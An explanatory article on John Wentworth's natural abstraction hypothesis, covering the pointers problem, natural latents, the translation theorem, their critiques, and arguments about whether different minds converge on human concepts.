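# The natural abstraction hypothesis and whether AI systems share human concepts

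## The problem of finding human concepts in an AI's world model, and the hypothesis about it

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world has compact summaries, that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones, and that everyday human concepts such as "tree" and "car" are among them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), developed it in a series of online essays that began in 2020. If an AI system that has only learned to predict things also learns human concepts, people may be able to find those concepts inside it and use them to specify what they want. If it learns different concepts, people first have to translate between its concepts and their own, and no general method for that exists.

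### What people value, and in whose terms

People care about trees, cars and each other, and care about quantum fields only indirectly, if at all. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why this causes a problem. Every mind has a *world model*, the part that represents how its environment works and that it uses for prediction. A human world model contains more than the light that reaches the eye. A person infers a tree from that light, including the roots underground and the far side of the trunk. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*, or latents. Nobody observes them directly, but a model uses them to explain what people do observe. Molecules are latents too, since no video of a tree, however long, determines the position of every atom in it. A world model's *ontology* is the set of concepts or variables it uses to describe the world.

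Wentworth claims that the things people care about, the inputs to their values, are mostly latent variables in their world models. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, though they may never find out. A comforting false report would not give them what they want, which is for the friend to actually be happy. Someone else may care about the happiness of ghosts, and then a helpful AI probably has nothing in the world to act on.

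If an AI built to serve such people adopts their world model, it inherits their mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a more accurate model of its own, the things they care about may not appear in it. Asking people directly does not solve this problem. Suppose an AI asks someone to rank several possible worlds from pictures. The person will rank a world lower if the pictures show mass graves, but not if nobody photographed the graves, so the AI may conclude that people want atrocities to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions can fail for a different reason, because their ontology may have no place for an action. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

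The pointers problem is the problem of identifying what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a given latent variable in a person's model, if anything does. In 2020, Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

### The forest example

Better prediction does not guarantee that an AI's world model will contain human concepts. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) shows that a system could predict everything about a forest without having a concept of trees.

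A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would contain the trees just as the real forest does, and someone could use it to work out which trunk will fall in a storm or how much shade there will be at noon. But its variables would be the positions and velocities of molecules, with none of them labeled "tree". To count the trees, or to instruct a machine to protect them, someone would need a rule for identifying trees from the molecules. Wentworth calls this rule the embedding of the concept in the model. The simulation would not supply the rule even though its predictions would already be as good as they can be, so prediction alone does not define "tree", and greater accuracy would not help.

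Writing the rule by hand works poorly. In *Pointing to a Flower* (2020), Wentworth tries low-level definitions of a single flower. One starts with a boundary around the flower, reads the DNA sequence shared by the cells inside, and defines the flower as everything within cell membranes that contain matching DNA, plus anything within a few microns of those membranes. This definition fails if the cells burst, which can happen in expansion microscopy, a technique that swells a specimen to make fine detail visible. Wentworth considers what remains to be the same flower. The definition also fails for clonal organisms, which share their DNA, and it doesn't apply to a chair.

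A trained neural network encodes each input as a pattern of internal activity, a long list of numbers called its *representation* of that input. Wentworth observes that in networks trained only for predictive power, "tree" often has a *simple embedding*, meaning an encoding that is easy to read off. It can be the activity of a single neuron or channel, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the activity of several neurons. This is surprising because the simulation predicts perfectly without a simple embedding, so something other than predictive power must produce it. Wentworth doubts that it is a quirk of one design, because it appears across various architectures and datasets. This evidence is informal, based on what people had noticed in the networks of the time, but it is enough to raise the question of why simple embeddings appear.

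His answer is that the simulation needs no concept of a tree because it constantly passes around information about every molecule. A real system doesn't have the capacity to do that, so it has to summarise. A good summary of a tree keeps whatever helps to predict things elsewhere.

### Same predictions, different insides

In the forest example, one model predicts perfectly but lacks a concept. A related problem is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in the 1970s that different theories can agree on every observation, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from this idea.

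A rotating gear makes the point with very little mathematics. It comes from Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work. One mind tracks the gear's rotational velocity ω and its temperature T. Another might track a mixture of the two, aω + bT, for some fixed numbers a and b. Now extend their case a little and let the second mind track two mixtures:

u = aω + bT and v = aω − bT

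As long as a and b are not zero, ω = (u + v)/2a and T = (u − v)/2b. The second mind therefore has all the information the first has and can make the same predictions. But none of its variables is the velocity, so someone looking inside it for how fast the gear turns would have to know to compute (u + v)/2a.

The sum in this example is easy, but in other systems it may not be. In AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes a system that encrypts all its inputs and decrypts all its outputs. Its behaviour could be optimal while everything in between looked like pure noise, so testing behaviour alone cannot reveal which concepts a system uses.

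However, people do manage to share concepts. Wentworth gives the example of a baby who learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. The baby must therefore already have a short list of things that a word could plausibly mean. This argument is persuasive about babies but bears less on AI, since humans have similar brains and lives, and Chan and colleagues count agreement among humans as only weak evidence about minds in general. Wentworth and Lorell add that neural networks seem to contain many human-interpretable concepts and that researchers can often merge separately trained networks into one that works. They regard convergence as largely the default outcome. Chan and colleagues,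 writing two years earlier, found the evidence from networks more mixed.

### The hypothesis and its three sub-claims

An *abstraction* is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. A *natural abstraction* keeps the information that matters for predicting distant parts of the world. If the hypothesis is right, many kinds of learner will use natural abstractions. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims.

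*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information that is relevant far away can be summarized in far fewer dimensions than the system has. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but a single number, its angle of rotation, is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. Electrical engineers likewise treat a resistor as a component that obeys V = IR and ignore its molecules. Wentworth also asks the reader to imagine early scientists studying a sled on a slope. Billions of things might conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen of them gives a consistent result.

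*Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures, biological or artificial, learn and use approximately the same summaries. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these are the summaries people use in everyday thought and language.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. To test them, he proposes simulating a realistic system in detail and computing what information reaches its distant parts. He would then check first whether that information is low-dimensional and then whether it matches objects that people recognise. He calls convergence "more mathematical" and hopes for theorems that state which learners will pick up which abstractions in which environments. In 2021 he was not yet sure what those theorems should look like, and he expected to need experiments to find out. Even with a finished theorem, researchers would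 still have to test whether a given AI is the kind of learner it covers.

The sub-claim of abstractability can hold while that of convergence fails. A computer chip, for example, abstracts well because one can ignore nearly all of its moving electrons and track only voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and track only logical ones and zeros. But another mind might discard different information and describe the same chip in terms that no engineer would recognise. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility to explain what the hypothesis rules out.

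Suppose every capable predictor of forests settled on the root system as its basic unit. A stand of aspen, whose many trunks can grow from one set of roots, would then count as a single thing, and a trunk would be only a part of it, like a branch. These learners would agree perfectly with one another but disagree with people about what there is to count, so there would be convergence without human-compatibility. This would be awkward for alignment, though much less so than no agreement at all, since one translation into human concepts would work for every system.

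Chan and colleagues interpret convergence to mean that different minds learn different subsets of the same fairly small set of concepts. One mind may track a gear's mass and another its temperature, but practically none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom inside the gear.

It is unclear which minds the "wide variety" includes. The review gives Wentworth's working guess as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", meaning systems shaped by a selection process, as animals are by evolution and neural networks are by training. In the interview he concedes that his mathematics does not yet address the question. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, takes the hypothesis to cover aliens and superintelligent machines as well. This vagueness makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always claim that a mind with strange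 concepts falls outside the class. The claim about human concepts has also softened somewhat. In 2021 the summaries were described as "exactly" the concepts that humans typically use, but in the 2022 interview they are the ones humans use "for the most part".

### The general hypothesis and Wentworth's account of it

Chan and colleagues distinguish two claims that both go by the name "natural abstraction hypothesis". Their Universality Hypothesis is the general claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The first can be true even if the second is false.

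In Wentworth's account, a concept summarises the information about a thing that is still relevant far away from it. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) gives the example of someone typing "4+3" into a computer, where the exact voltages in the processor make no difference to anything more than a few microns away and only the numbers that pass in and out matter. Likewise, an astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat other stars as points with a mass. With a tree, noise in the air wipes out information about the exact arrangement of its molecules, and the concept "tree" summarises the information that still reaches the observer. The distance may be in space, in time or along a chain of causes. The later, formal version requires that two parts of the world be independent of each other given a latent variable, which represents the concept, and that either part alone be enough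 to work out that variable.

*Public Static: What is Abstraction?* (2020) explains why abstraction should be defined in terms of distance. Wentworth begins with a more obvious definition, in which one chooses a set of questions about a system, keeps the information that bears on them, and discards the rest. Any summary qualifies under that definition, because one can always choose the questions that it happens to answer. Asking what one can predict far away avoids this problem, because that question does not depend on the summary being examined.

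Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, instead defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can answer a set of queries about a system. Under this definition, two minds share abstractions to the extent that they need answers to the same questions. The general hypothesis then becomes a claim that different minds need many of the same answers, which might still be true. Chan and colleagues support natural abstractions with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but not how each hair moves, and the same is true of nearly any other creature that deals with cats. The example fits either definition.

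Evidence for one claim therefore does not necessarily support the other. If two networks both encode "tree", that supports the general hypothesis, but it is little evidence for the mathematical claim about distance, since the networks may agree only because they were trained to answer the same questions. Conversely, Wentworth's theorems may be sound even if "tree" or "person" fails to meet their conditions.

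### Origin

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and economics. In the AXRP interview, he explains that biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information and made decisions, yet their models are large systems of chemical dynamics in which nothing corresponds to a goal or a belief. Financial markets puzzled him in a similar way. He wanted a method for working out such systems' world models from their low-level workings, and found that he first needed to explain what makes something a high-level object.

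The essays collected as *Abstraction 2020* largely record that work. They start with causal models and reach information at a distance about halfway through. *Alignment By Default* and *The Pointers Problem* followed in the same year and connected the idea to human values. The 2021 essay set out the three sub-claims and a plan, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, to build what Wentworth called an "abstraction thermometer". This algorithm would take in an environment and return its abstractions in a standard form.

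The field is still small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it has between one and ten full-time researchers. The entry also lists condensation, a separate theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, alongside Wentworth's work. In October 2024, AISafety.info said the hypothesis still lacked a good technical definition. The 2025 paper by Wentworth and David Lorell proves an answer to a narrower question. Two agents that make the same predictions about some observable part of the world may explain it with different latents. The paper gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of whatever latent the other uses.

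## What makes an abstraction natural: mediation, redundancy and the translation theorem

The mathematics of natural abstractions started from the question of what someone far away from a thing can still find out about it. Wentworth's first general answer was the *telephone theorem*, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The theorem he and Lorell proved in 2025 compares two parts of the world directly, rather than through a chain of intermediates.

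### The telephone theorem

Suppose the message is a yes or no, each equally likely, and each player mishears it one time in a hundred. The original message carries one bit, the standard unit of information. The first player to hear it has about 0.92 bits about the original. After a hundred whispers, about 0.013 bits are left, and the last player guesses the original correctly only 57 times in 100.

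Now let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be any chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before it. The information that Mₙ carries about M₁ can never rise from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero. It therefore levels off, and far enough down the chain each further step loses almost nothing. One summary captures everything in Mₙ that bears on M₁, namely the probabilities that someone who knew only Mₙ should give to each possible value of M₁:

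fₙ(Mₙ) = P[M₁ | Mₙ]

By the telephone theorem, this summary stops changing in the limit, where fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) become equal. Wentworth concluded that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only a quantity with the same value in both Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ can conserve it. In a physical system, nested shells around an object correspond to the players, since any influence the object has on a distant observer must pass through every shell.

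He also wanted the theorem for a practical reason. Working out directly what one end of a chair reveals about the other requires a table that grows exponentially with the number of patches of wood. Finding conserved quantities only requires solving equations, which is hard but much more feasible.

Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote out a full proof for *Natural Abstractions*, think the theorem establishes less than Wentworth's gloss suggests. It concerns the limit, and at any finite distance the match may be inexact. For example, suppose the players in the game improve down the line, so that they err once in 100 times, then once in 1,000, then once in 10,000, and so on. About 0.91 bits then survive however long the line is, although no player ever hears perfectly. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the summary, so it still applies when every player repeats every word correctly and the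 summary is the whole message.

The answer also depends on which shells someone chooses to draw. Wentworth's later definitions avoid the shells by picking out information that is present in many places. The speed of a rotating gear qualifies because anyone can estimate it from a small patch of the metal and the patch's distance from the axle, but the velocity of a single atom does not.

### Mediation and redundancy

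Suppose a sealed box of gas has settled to one temperature, and let X₁ and X₂ each give the position and velocity of every molecule in one of two well-separated pockets of the gas. Wentworth and Lorell call such variables observables, and they place two conditions on a latent variable Λ that is supposed to summarise what the observables have in common.

*Mediation* is the condition that X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once Λ is known:

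P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Finding fast molecules in one pocket of gas is a reason to expect them in the other, because it is evidence about the temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about one pocket by inspecting the other, because chaotic motion has scrambled all other information.

*Redundancy* is the condition that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

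Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature very nearly meets this condition, since either pocket contains enough molecules to measure it precisely. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Either condition alone is easy to satisfy with something useless. The complete state of one pocket, X₁, satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. But it fails redundancy, because it can't be worked out from the other pocket. Whether the gas is hotter than 300 kelvin satisfies redundancy, because either pocket reveals the answer. But it fails mediation, because even if the answer is yes, the pockets remain correlated, since both might be at 310 kelvin or both at 400. A natural latent has to explain the whole correlation using only information that each part reveals.

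Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so each condition needs a measure of error. The redundancy error for X₁ is the entropy H(Λ | X₁), the average number of bits still needed to determine Λ once X₁ is known. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the observables still share once Λ is known. Both errors are zero when the conditions hold exactly.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

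The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, which may come from different minds. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant between them, then anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

Let Λ′ be the colour of a bicycle, and let X₁ and X₂ be two patches of a photograph of its frame. Suppose that knowing Λ still left both red and blue possible. The patches are independent given Λ, so one could show red and the other blue in the same photograph. But by redundancy both patches always give the same colour, so Λ must determine the colour.

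With approximate conditions, the proof becomes a matter of counting bits. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof as an alternative to the diagrams of the original, and the argument for two observables takes two inequalities. What someone who knows only Λ lacks about Λ′ consists of a part that X₁ would supply and a part that even X₁ would not:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

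The part that X₁ would supply can't be larger than what X₁ reveals about X₂ and Λ′ together. That amounts to the mediation error plus, at most, whatever X₂ leaves open about Λ′:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Putting the inequalities together gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

So the uncertainty remaining about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error of Λ plus the redundancy error of Λ′ for each of the two observables. If all three errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′.

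A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines every redundant latent, so a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator and the largest redundant latent. For the same reason, if two minds each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other.

### What one agent can guarantee about another

Now suppose that Alice explains the observables with a latent Λᴬ and Bob explains them with a latent Λᴮ. Alice doesn't know what Bob's latent is, but she wants to be sure that hers is a function of it. The translation theorem rests on four assumptions:

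- Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that each has a model that gives probabilities to the observables and to some latents.
- They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The two need not be separate in space or time, although that is the usual picture.
- Each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it fully explains why they are correlated.

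Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ is, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂.

The "if" half follows from the previous theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, the guarantee has to cover every latent Bob might use. He might use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, as explained above, so Λᴬ has to be a function of X₁. He might instead use X₂, so Λᴬ has to be a function of X₂ as well. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent meets the mediation condition by assumption.

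The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. If Alice tracks the temperature of the gas and Bob tracks both its temperature and the colour of the box, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not the reverse.

The "only if" half is also weaker than it may look. It allows for a Bob who explains the link between two pockets of gas by memorising every molecule in one of them, which would be a very odd way to think and impossible for a learner with limited memory. Alice may well share a concept with the people she actually meets even though it is not a natural latent, but she has no proof that everyone would share it. Whether real learners settle on natural latents is a separate question, on which Wentworth and Lorell offer only intuitions.

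A more technical worry about the proof is that it gives Alice's and Bob's latents a joint probability distribution even though they belong to different models. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* acknowledges that readers may find this suspect and suggests replacing entropies with the lengths of the shortest programs that produce particular values. The worry has little force in the exact case, because Alice's latent is then a function of X₁, which also appears in Bob's model.

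### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell test the bound on a coin. Carol considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the majority side of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own majority side exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same majority side, and by exact calculation it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch. A rough estimate gives about the same number. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority side is in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53.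 That range covers 6% of the possible coins, and each leaves about one bit of uncertainty, for an average of 0.06 bits across all coins.

The bound in the paper's theorem includes the larger redundancy error twice, so someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority side. The inequality above uses the separate errors instead, which halves the bound to 0.058 bits.

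*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" by low entropy and leaves open whether that implies any other sense of the phrase. For a latent with separate values, such as heads or tails, a standard inequality shows that the probability of the best guess being wrong is at most half the number of missing bits. If 0.12 bits are missing, someone who knows a coin's bias will therefore be wrong about the majority side in at most 6% of cases. Errors are more likely the closer the coin is to fair. The guess almost never fails when the bias is 0.8, but it is no better than chance when the coin is perfectly fair. The average error can therefore be small even if the guess fails completely in a few cases, and those may be the ones that someone cares about.

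The majority side is redundant but isn't a natural latent, because it explains too little of the information the two batches share. By a rough calculation they share nearly four bits, and the majority side accounts for less than one. Someone who knows only that heads were in the majority, and then sees 900 heads in the first batch, should expect about 900 in the second.

### Two test scores with no natural latent

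Natural latents do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that two observables have an exact natural latent if and only if some quantity always has the same value in both, and the observables are independent given that value. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") describes the same condition in terms of blocks. In a table with the values of X₁ down the side and those of X₂ along the top, all the probability must lie in blocks that share no rows or columns, and the observables must be independent within each block. The block's label is then the natural latent.

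Many ordinary correlations do not have this form. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are a person's scores on two tests, that together they follow a Gaussian distribution (the two-variable bell curve), and that their correlation is 0.5. The information they share is

−½ log₂(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.21 bits

An exact natural latent would require functions with f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for every person. But any score on one test can occur with any score on the other, even if some pairs are unlikely, so the functions can always agree only if both give the same constant value for everyone. A constant contains no information about the scores, so they remain correlated given it, and mediation fails.

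Alice may explain the correlation between two test scores by a hidden ability that affects both, and this ability can be a valid mediator. Bob may believe that practice on the first test affects the second, and use the first score as his mediator. They make identical predictions, but Alice cannot work out the ability exactly from the first score.

Settling for an approximate latent doesn't help much here. The obvious candidate is whether the person is above average, but the two tests agree on that for only two people in three. Even the exact score on one test leaves at least 0.79 bits of uncertainty about whether the score on the other is above average. That error is much larger than the 0.21 bits of information the tests share, which the latent is meant to explain. A constant latent would explain none of that information and still have a smaller total error.

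Now suppose the person takes 200 tests, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and X₁ and X₂ are the complete results of 100 tests each. The averages of the two halves have a correlation of 0.99, and they fall on the same side of the population average more than 95% of the time. So the same ability can be nearly redundant over large collections of data but far from redundant over single scores.

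### Stochastic natural latents and a disputed proof

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker redundancy condition. It requires only that someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about the latent from X₂, and vice versa, so neither observable has to reveal the latent completely. A natural latent that meets this condition is called *stochastic*, while one that each observable fully determines is called *deterministic*.

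In the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gave the example of a bathroom mirror and a person's skin. On a cold day the mirror fogs and the person has goose pimples. The temperature explains the correlation, and someone who has looked at the mirror learns little more about the temperature from the skin. But neither observation gives the temperature in degrees. The nearest deterministic latent would be coarser, roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror". Another reader pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples start at about the temperature at which the mirror fogs.

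The difference affects translation. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* gives an earlier form of the argument, which guaranteed only that Alice's natural latent was a "stochastic function" of Bob's. Someone who knew Bob's latent could work out how probable each value of Alice's was, but not which value was correct. In the forum version of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell describe this as an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything" in a paper from the year before. The 2025 paper uses deterministic latents throughout.

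This would lose no generality if every approximate stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was about as good. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this was true. They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own proof in August. It contained an invalid step that they could not repair, and the problem was open again when they added a correction to the 2025 paper.

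In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, developed with the help of large language models and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error no larger than a fixed constant times that of the best stochastic latent, which settles the conjecture in that form. Someone who had independently formalised the conjecture confirmed that the proof also covered their version.

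The remaining difficulty is the size of the constant. The first proof gave 1,771, and contributors soon brought it down to 96, while numerical experiments suggest that the true value is around 2. In the example of Carol's coin, a second batch of 1,000 flips adds about half a bit to what the first batch reveals about the bias, and the same holds with the batches reversed, so the bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit. Larger batches do not reduce this error. With a constant of 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, which is useless because the batches share fewer than four bits of information. A constant near 2 would make the bound informative.

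### The choice of variables

Everything so far depends on how the agents divide up what they observe. Chan and colleagues consider two particles that are always on the same side of a dividing line. The position of either particle reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could equally well record the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which together contain exactly the same information. The centre of mass still reveals the side but the distance does not, so the side is no longer redundant.

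Wentworth replies that physics supplies the division. Influences travel from each patch of space to its neighbours, and variables that blend the states of five distant patches make no sense, since no animal would sense such blends by default. This leaves open how to describe the inside of each patch, but he considers that freedom harmless. He is right for the 2025 theorems, because if Alice replaces X₁ with any reversible redescription of X₁ alone, she can still work out everything she could before.

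The reviewers remained tentatively sceptical, because physicists routinely use the centre of mass, and because a long series of local redescriptions, applied to overlapping patches, can add up to one that mixes distant parts of the system. But physicists who study how classical facts emerge from quantum mechanics have a similar problem with their own definitions, and several also appeal to locality in space, which makes Wentworth's answer look less like special pleading.

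In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume agreement about the division rather than deriving it from physics. This is more candid but doesn't answer the objection. Locality also gives little guidance when the data are not regions of space. Physics doesn't determine whether to treat 200 test scores as two halves or as 200 separate observables, and whether ability is close to being a natural latent depends on that choice.

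### Finite systems, and whether natural latents are common or small

A further problem with the telephone theorem was that its infinite limit would discard most of the concepts people use. Chan and colleagues note that the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise destroys every trace of it before it can reach another galaxy.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, was more critical in a March 2023 review. He examined another of Wentworth's definitions, which uses resampling. The procedure picks one variable at random from a large set, redraws its value given all the others, and repeats this indefinitely. Any information that survives must have been present in more than one variable. Wentworth claimed that, once the surviving information is known, other knowledge about any part of the system becomes useless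 for predicting variables far along a sequence. Soares found that the claim held only for infinitely many variables, and he constructed a case in which the infinite system does not behave like the limit of the finite ones. He considered the flaw fatal because he wanted a theory that would apply to finite collections of things, such as windows, though he expected that someone could repair the theorem.

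Wentworth agreed that finite systems were the right setting and later admitted that they were harder to work with than he had expected. The 2025 theorems largely answer this objection. They apply to two finite observables, give their errors in bits and don't rely on taking a limit. But the error bound grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell advise pooling observables, for example by treating 1,000 die rolls as two groups of 500.

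They also describe a finite analogue of the telephone theorem. If a marble sits in a tray with two deep hollows and someone shakes the tray gently for a minute, the marble's final position within its hollow has almost nothing to do with where it started, but it is almost certainly still in the same hollow. The hollow it occupies is therefore an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. It need not remain one after a year of shaking.

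How often natural latents occur in the world is a separate question. Soares had raised it about another of Wentworth's results, a generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. Roughly, if a small summary captures everything that a large body of data reveals about some underlying parameters, then most of the data must follow a mathematically simple family of distributions. Soares objected that assuming such a summary exists nearly assumes the conclusion, because the puzzle is why such summaries are so common. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap in the theorems. The 2025 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an exact natural latent to exist. It supports the approximate cases, such as the gas and the die, with informal arguments, and has no theorem about how many real systems are like them.

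A natural latent need not be small either. If X₁ and X₂ are two copies of an encyclopedia, the entire text is a natural latent over them, since either copy reveals it and it explains everything they have in common. Wentworth once wrote that low-dimensional summaries were "basically proven" for most physical systems. Chan and colleagues objected that no theorem addressed dimension. Wentworth accepted this and explained that he had relied on intuitions from physics to assume that conserved quantities are few in practice, which is arguably false in general.

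Abstractability, the sub-claim that the world has compact summaries, therefore still depends on observation. Wentworth's early attempts to compute such summaries had mixed results. An attempt with a collaborator in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, basically did not work, but a related calculation inside an image-generating network went quite well. Neither experiment had been published when Chan and colleagues wrote their review.

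### "A function of" and "easy to read off"

If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, then Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about hers, but the translation may still be infeasible to compute. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to perform but infeasible to undo. If Bob stores a very long latent in scrambled form, each scrambled value corresponds to exactly one original, so no information is lost and the theorem fully applies. But recovering the original could take Alice longer than the age of the universe.

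Even without scrambling, the theorem does not pick out individual concepts. Two patches of a gear both reveal its rotational velocity ω and its temperature T, so the pair (ω, T) is an approximate natural latent over them. The pair of mixtures (u, v) from the earlier gear example is one too, because each pair determines the other, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer ω and T. Chan and colleagues object more generally that the mathematics defines all of the shared information at once without dividing it into separate concepts, although people plainly have separate concepts of speed and heat.

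The objection matters for simple embeddings, since no theorem about entropy can explain why a concept is easy to find in a network. Chan and colleagues point to existing work on a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation, but they expect that extending the results to representations may need significant changes. Wentworth agreed completely, and wrote in 2023 that encoding had been his main work for the past month and would probably remain so for the near future. The 2025 theorems are still only about information, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still figure out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard.

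## Why different minds should arrive at the same abstractions, and why they might not

A natural latent carries over to the model of any agent that meets the translation theorem's conditions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to form a natural latent in the first place. The hypothesis therefore also needs an argument about learners. Minds that share an environment, have limited capacity and must predict or act in many different situations will look for the summaries that use the least capacity and still work. If only one set of such summaries exists, they should all end up with it.

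### How limited memory and missing inputs favour natural latents

Suppose a walker visits a northern wood, takes some notes, and later has to predict what a southern wood looks like. The walker can tell the season from either wood, and recording it takes two bits because the four seasons are equally likely. Each wood also has six bits of detail, such as which trunks have fallen, that are unrelated to the other wood. The season is then an exact natural latent between the two woods.

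A full record of the northern wood takes eight bits. Let M be any shorter notes on that wood that predict the southern one just as well. Someone who has M learns nothing more about the southern wood from the northern one, so M mediates between them. Every mediator determines every redundant latent, so M determines the season, and its size is

H(M) = H(season) + H(M | season) = 2 + H(M | season)

The smallest adequate notes therefore take two bits. In notes of that size H(M | season) is zero, so they record only the season, though the labels may differ. Walkers who keep their notes as short as they can without predicting worse will all keep this same summary.

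A need for robustness leads to the same summary. If fog may hide either wood, the walker wants a label that can be identified from either wood alone, which is the redundancy condition. "Winter or not" meets this condition but carries less information than the season. No label that meets it can carry more, because the season is a natural latent, and a natural latent determines every redundant label.

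One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work expects natural latents to be common wherever minds compress highly redundant observations. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that compact summaries must exist fairly often for science to work the way it does.

The argument weakens when memory is too small to hold the whole natural latent. With only one bit, the walker has to lump the four seasons into two groups. There are three ways to split them into pairs, and each keeps exactly one bit of information about the southern wood, so prediction in general gives no reason to prefer any of them. Someone worried about ice will choose a different split from someone who picks fruit. Real minds discard most of what they could learn from their surroundings, so they may often face the same choice.

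The argument for convergence also weakens when no natural latent exists. For the two test scores with a correlation of 0.5, any summary of one score loses information about the other unless it keeps the exact score, so learners who start from different tests keep different numbers.

### Different senses and surroundings

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. It challenges the convergence argument by changing one feature of the learners at a time.

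A person on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants avoid contact with outsiders, presumably has no concept of a laptop. Wentworth accepts in a comment that learners converge only if their environments are mostly the same.

Wentworth disagrees with the critic about senses. The critic imagines two learners that explore the same world with the same goals, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first forms a concept of blue. Wentworth answers that learners with different sensors can still converge, but the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be. Humans can't see ultraviolet light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The learner with the black-and-white camera could likewise recover colour by photographing the scene through red, green and blue filters, as early colour photographers did.

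This is a good answer about where inquiry ends up, but it helps much less with any particular system today, because a defender can always blame a missing concept on a lack of capability. People felt the warmth of infrared radiation throughout history before William Herschel identified it in 1800.

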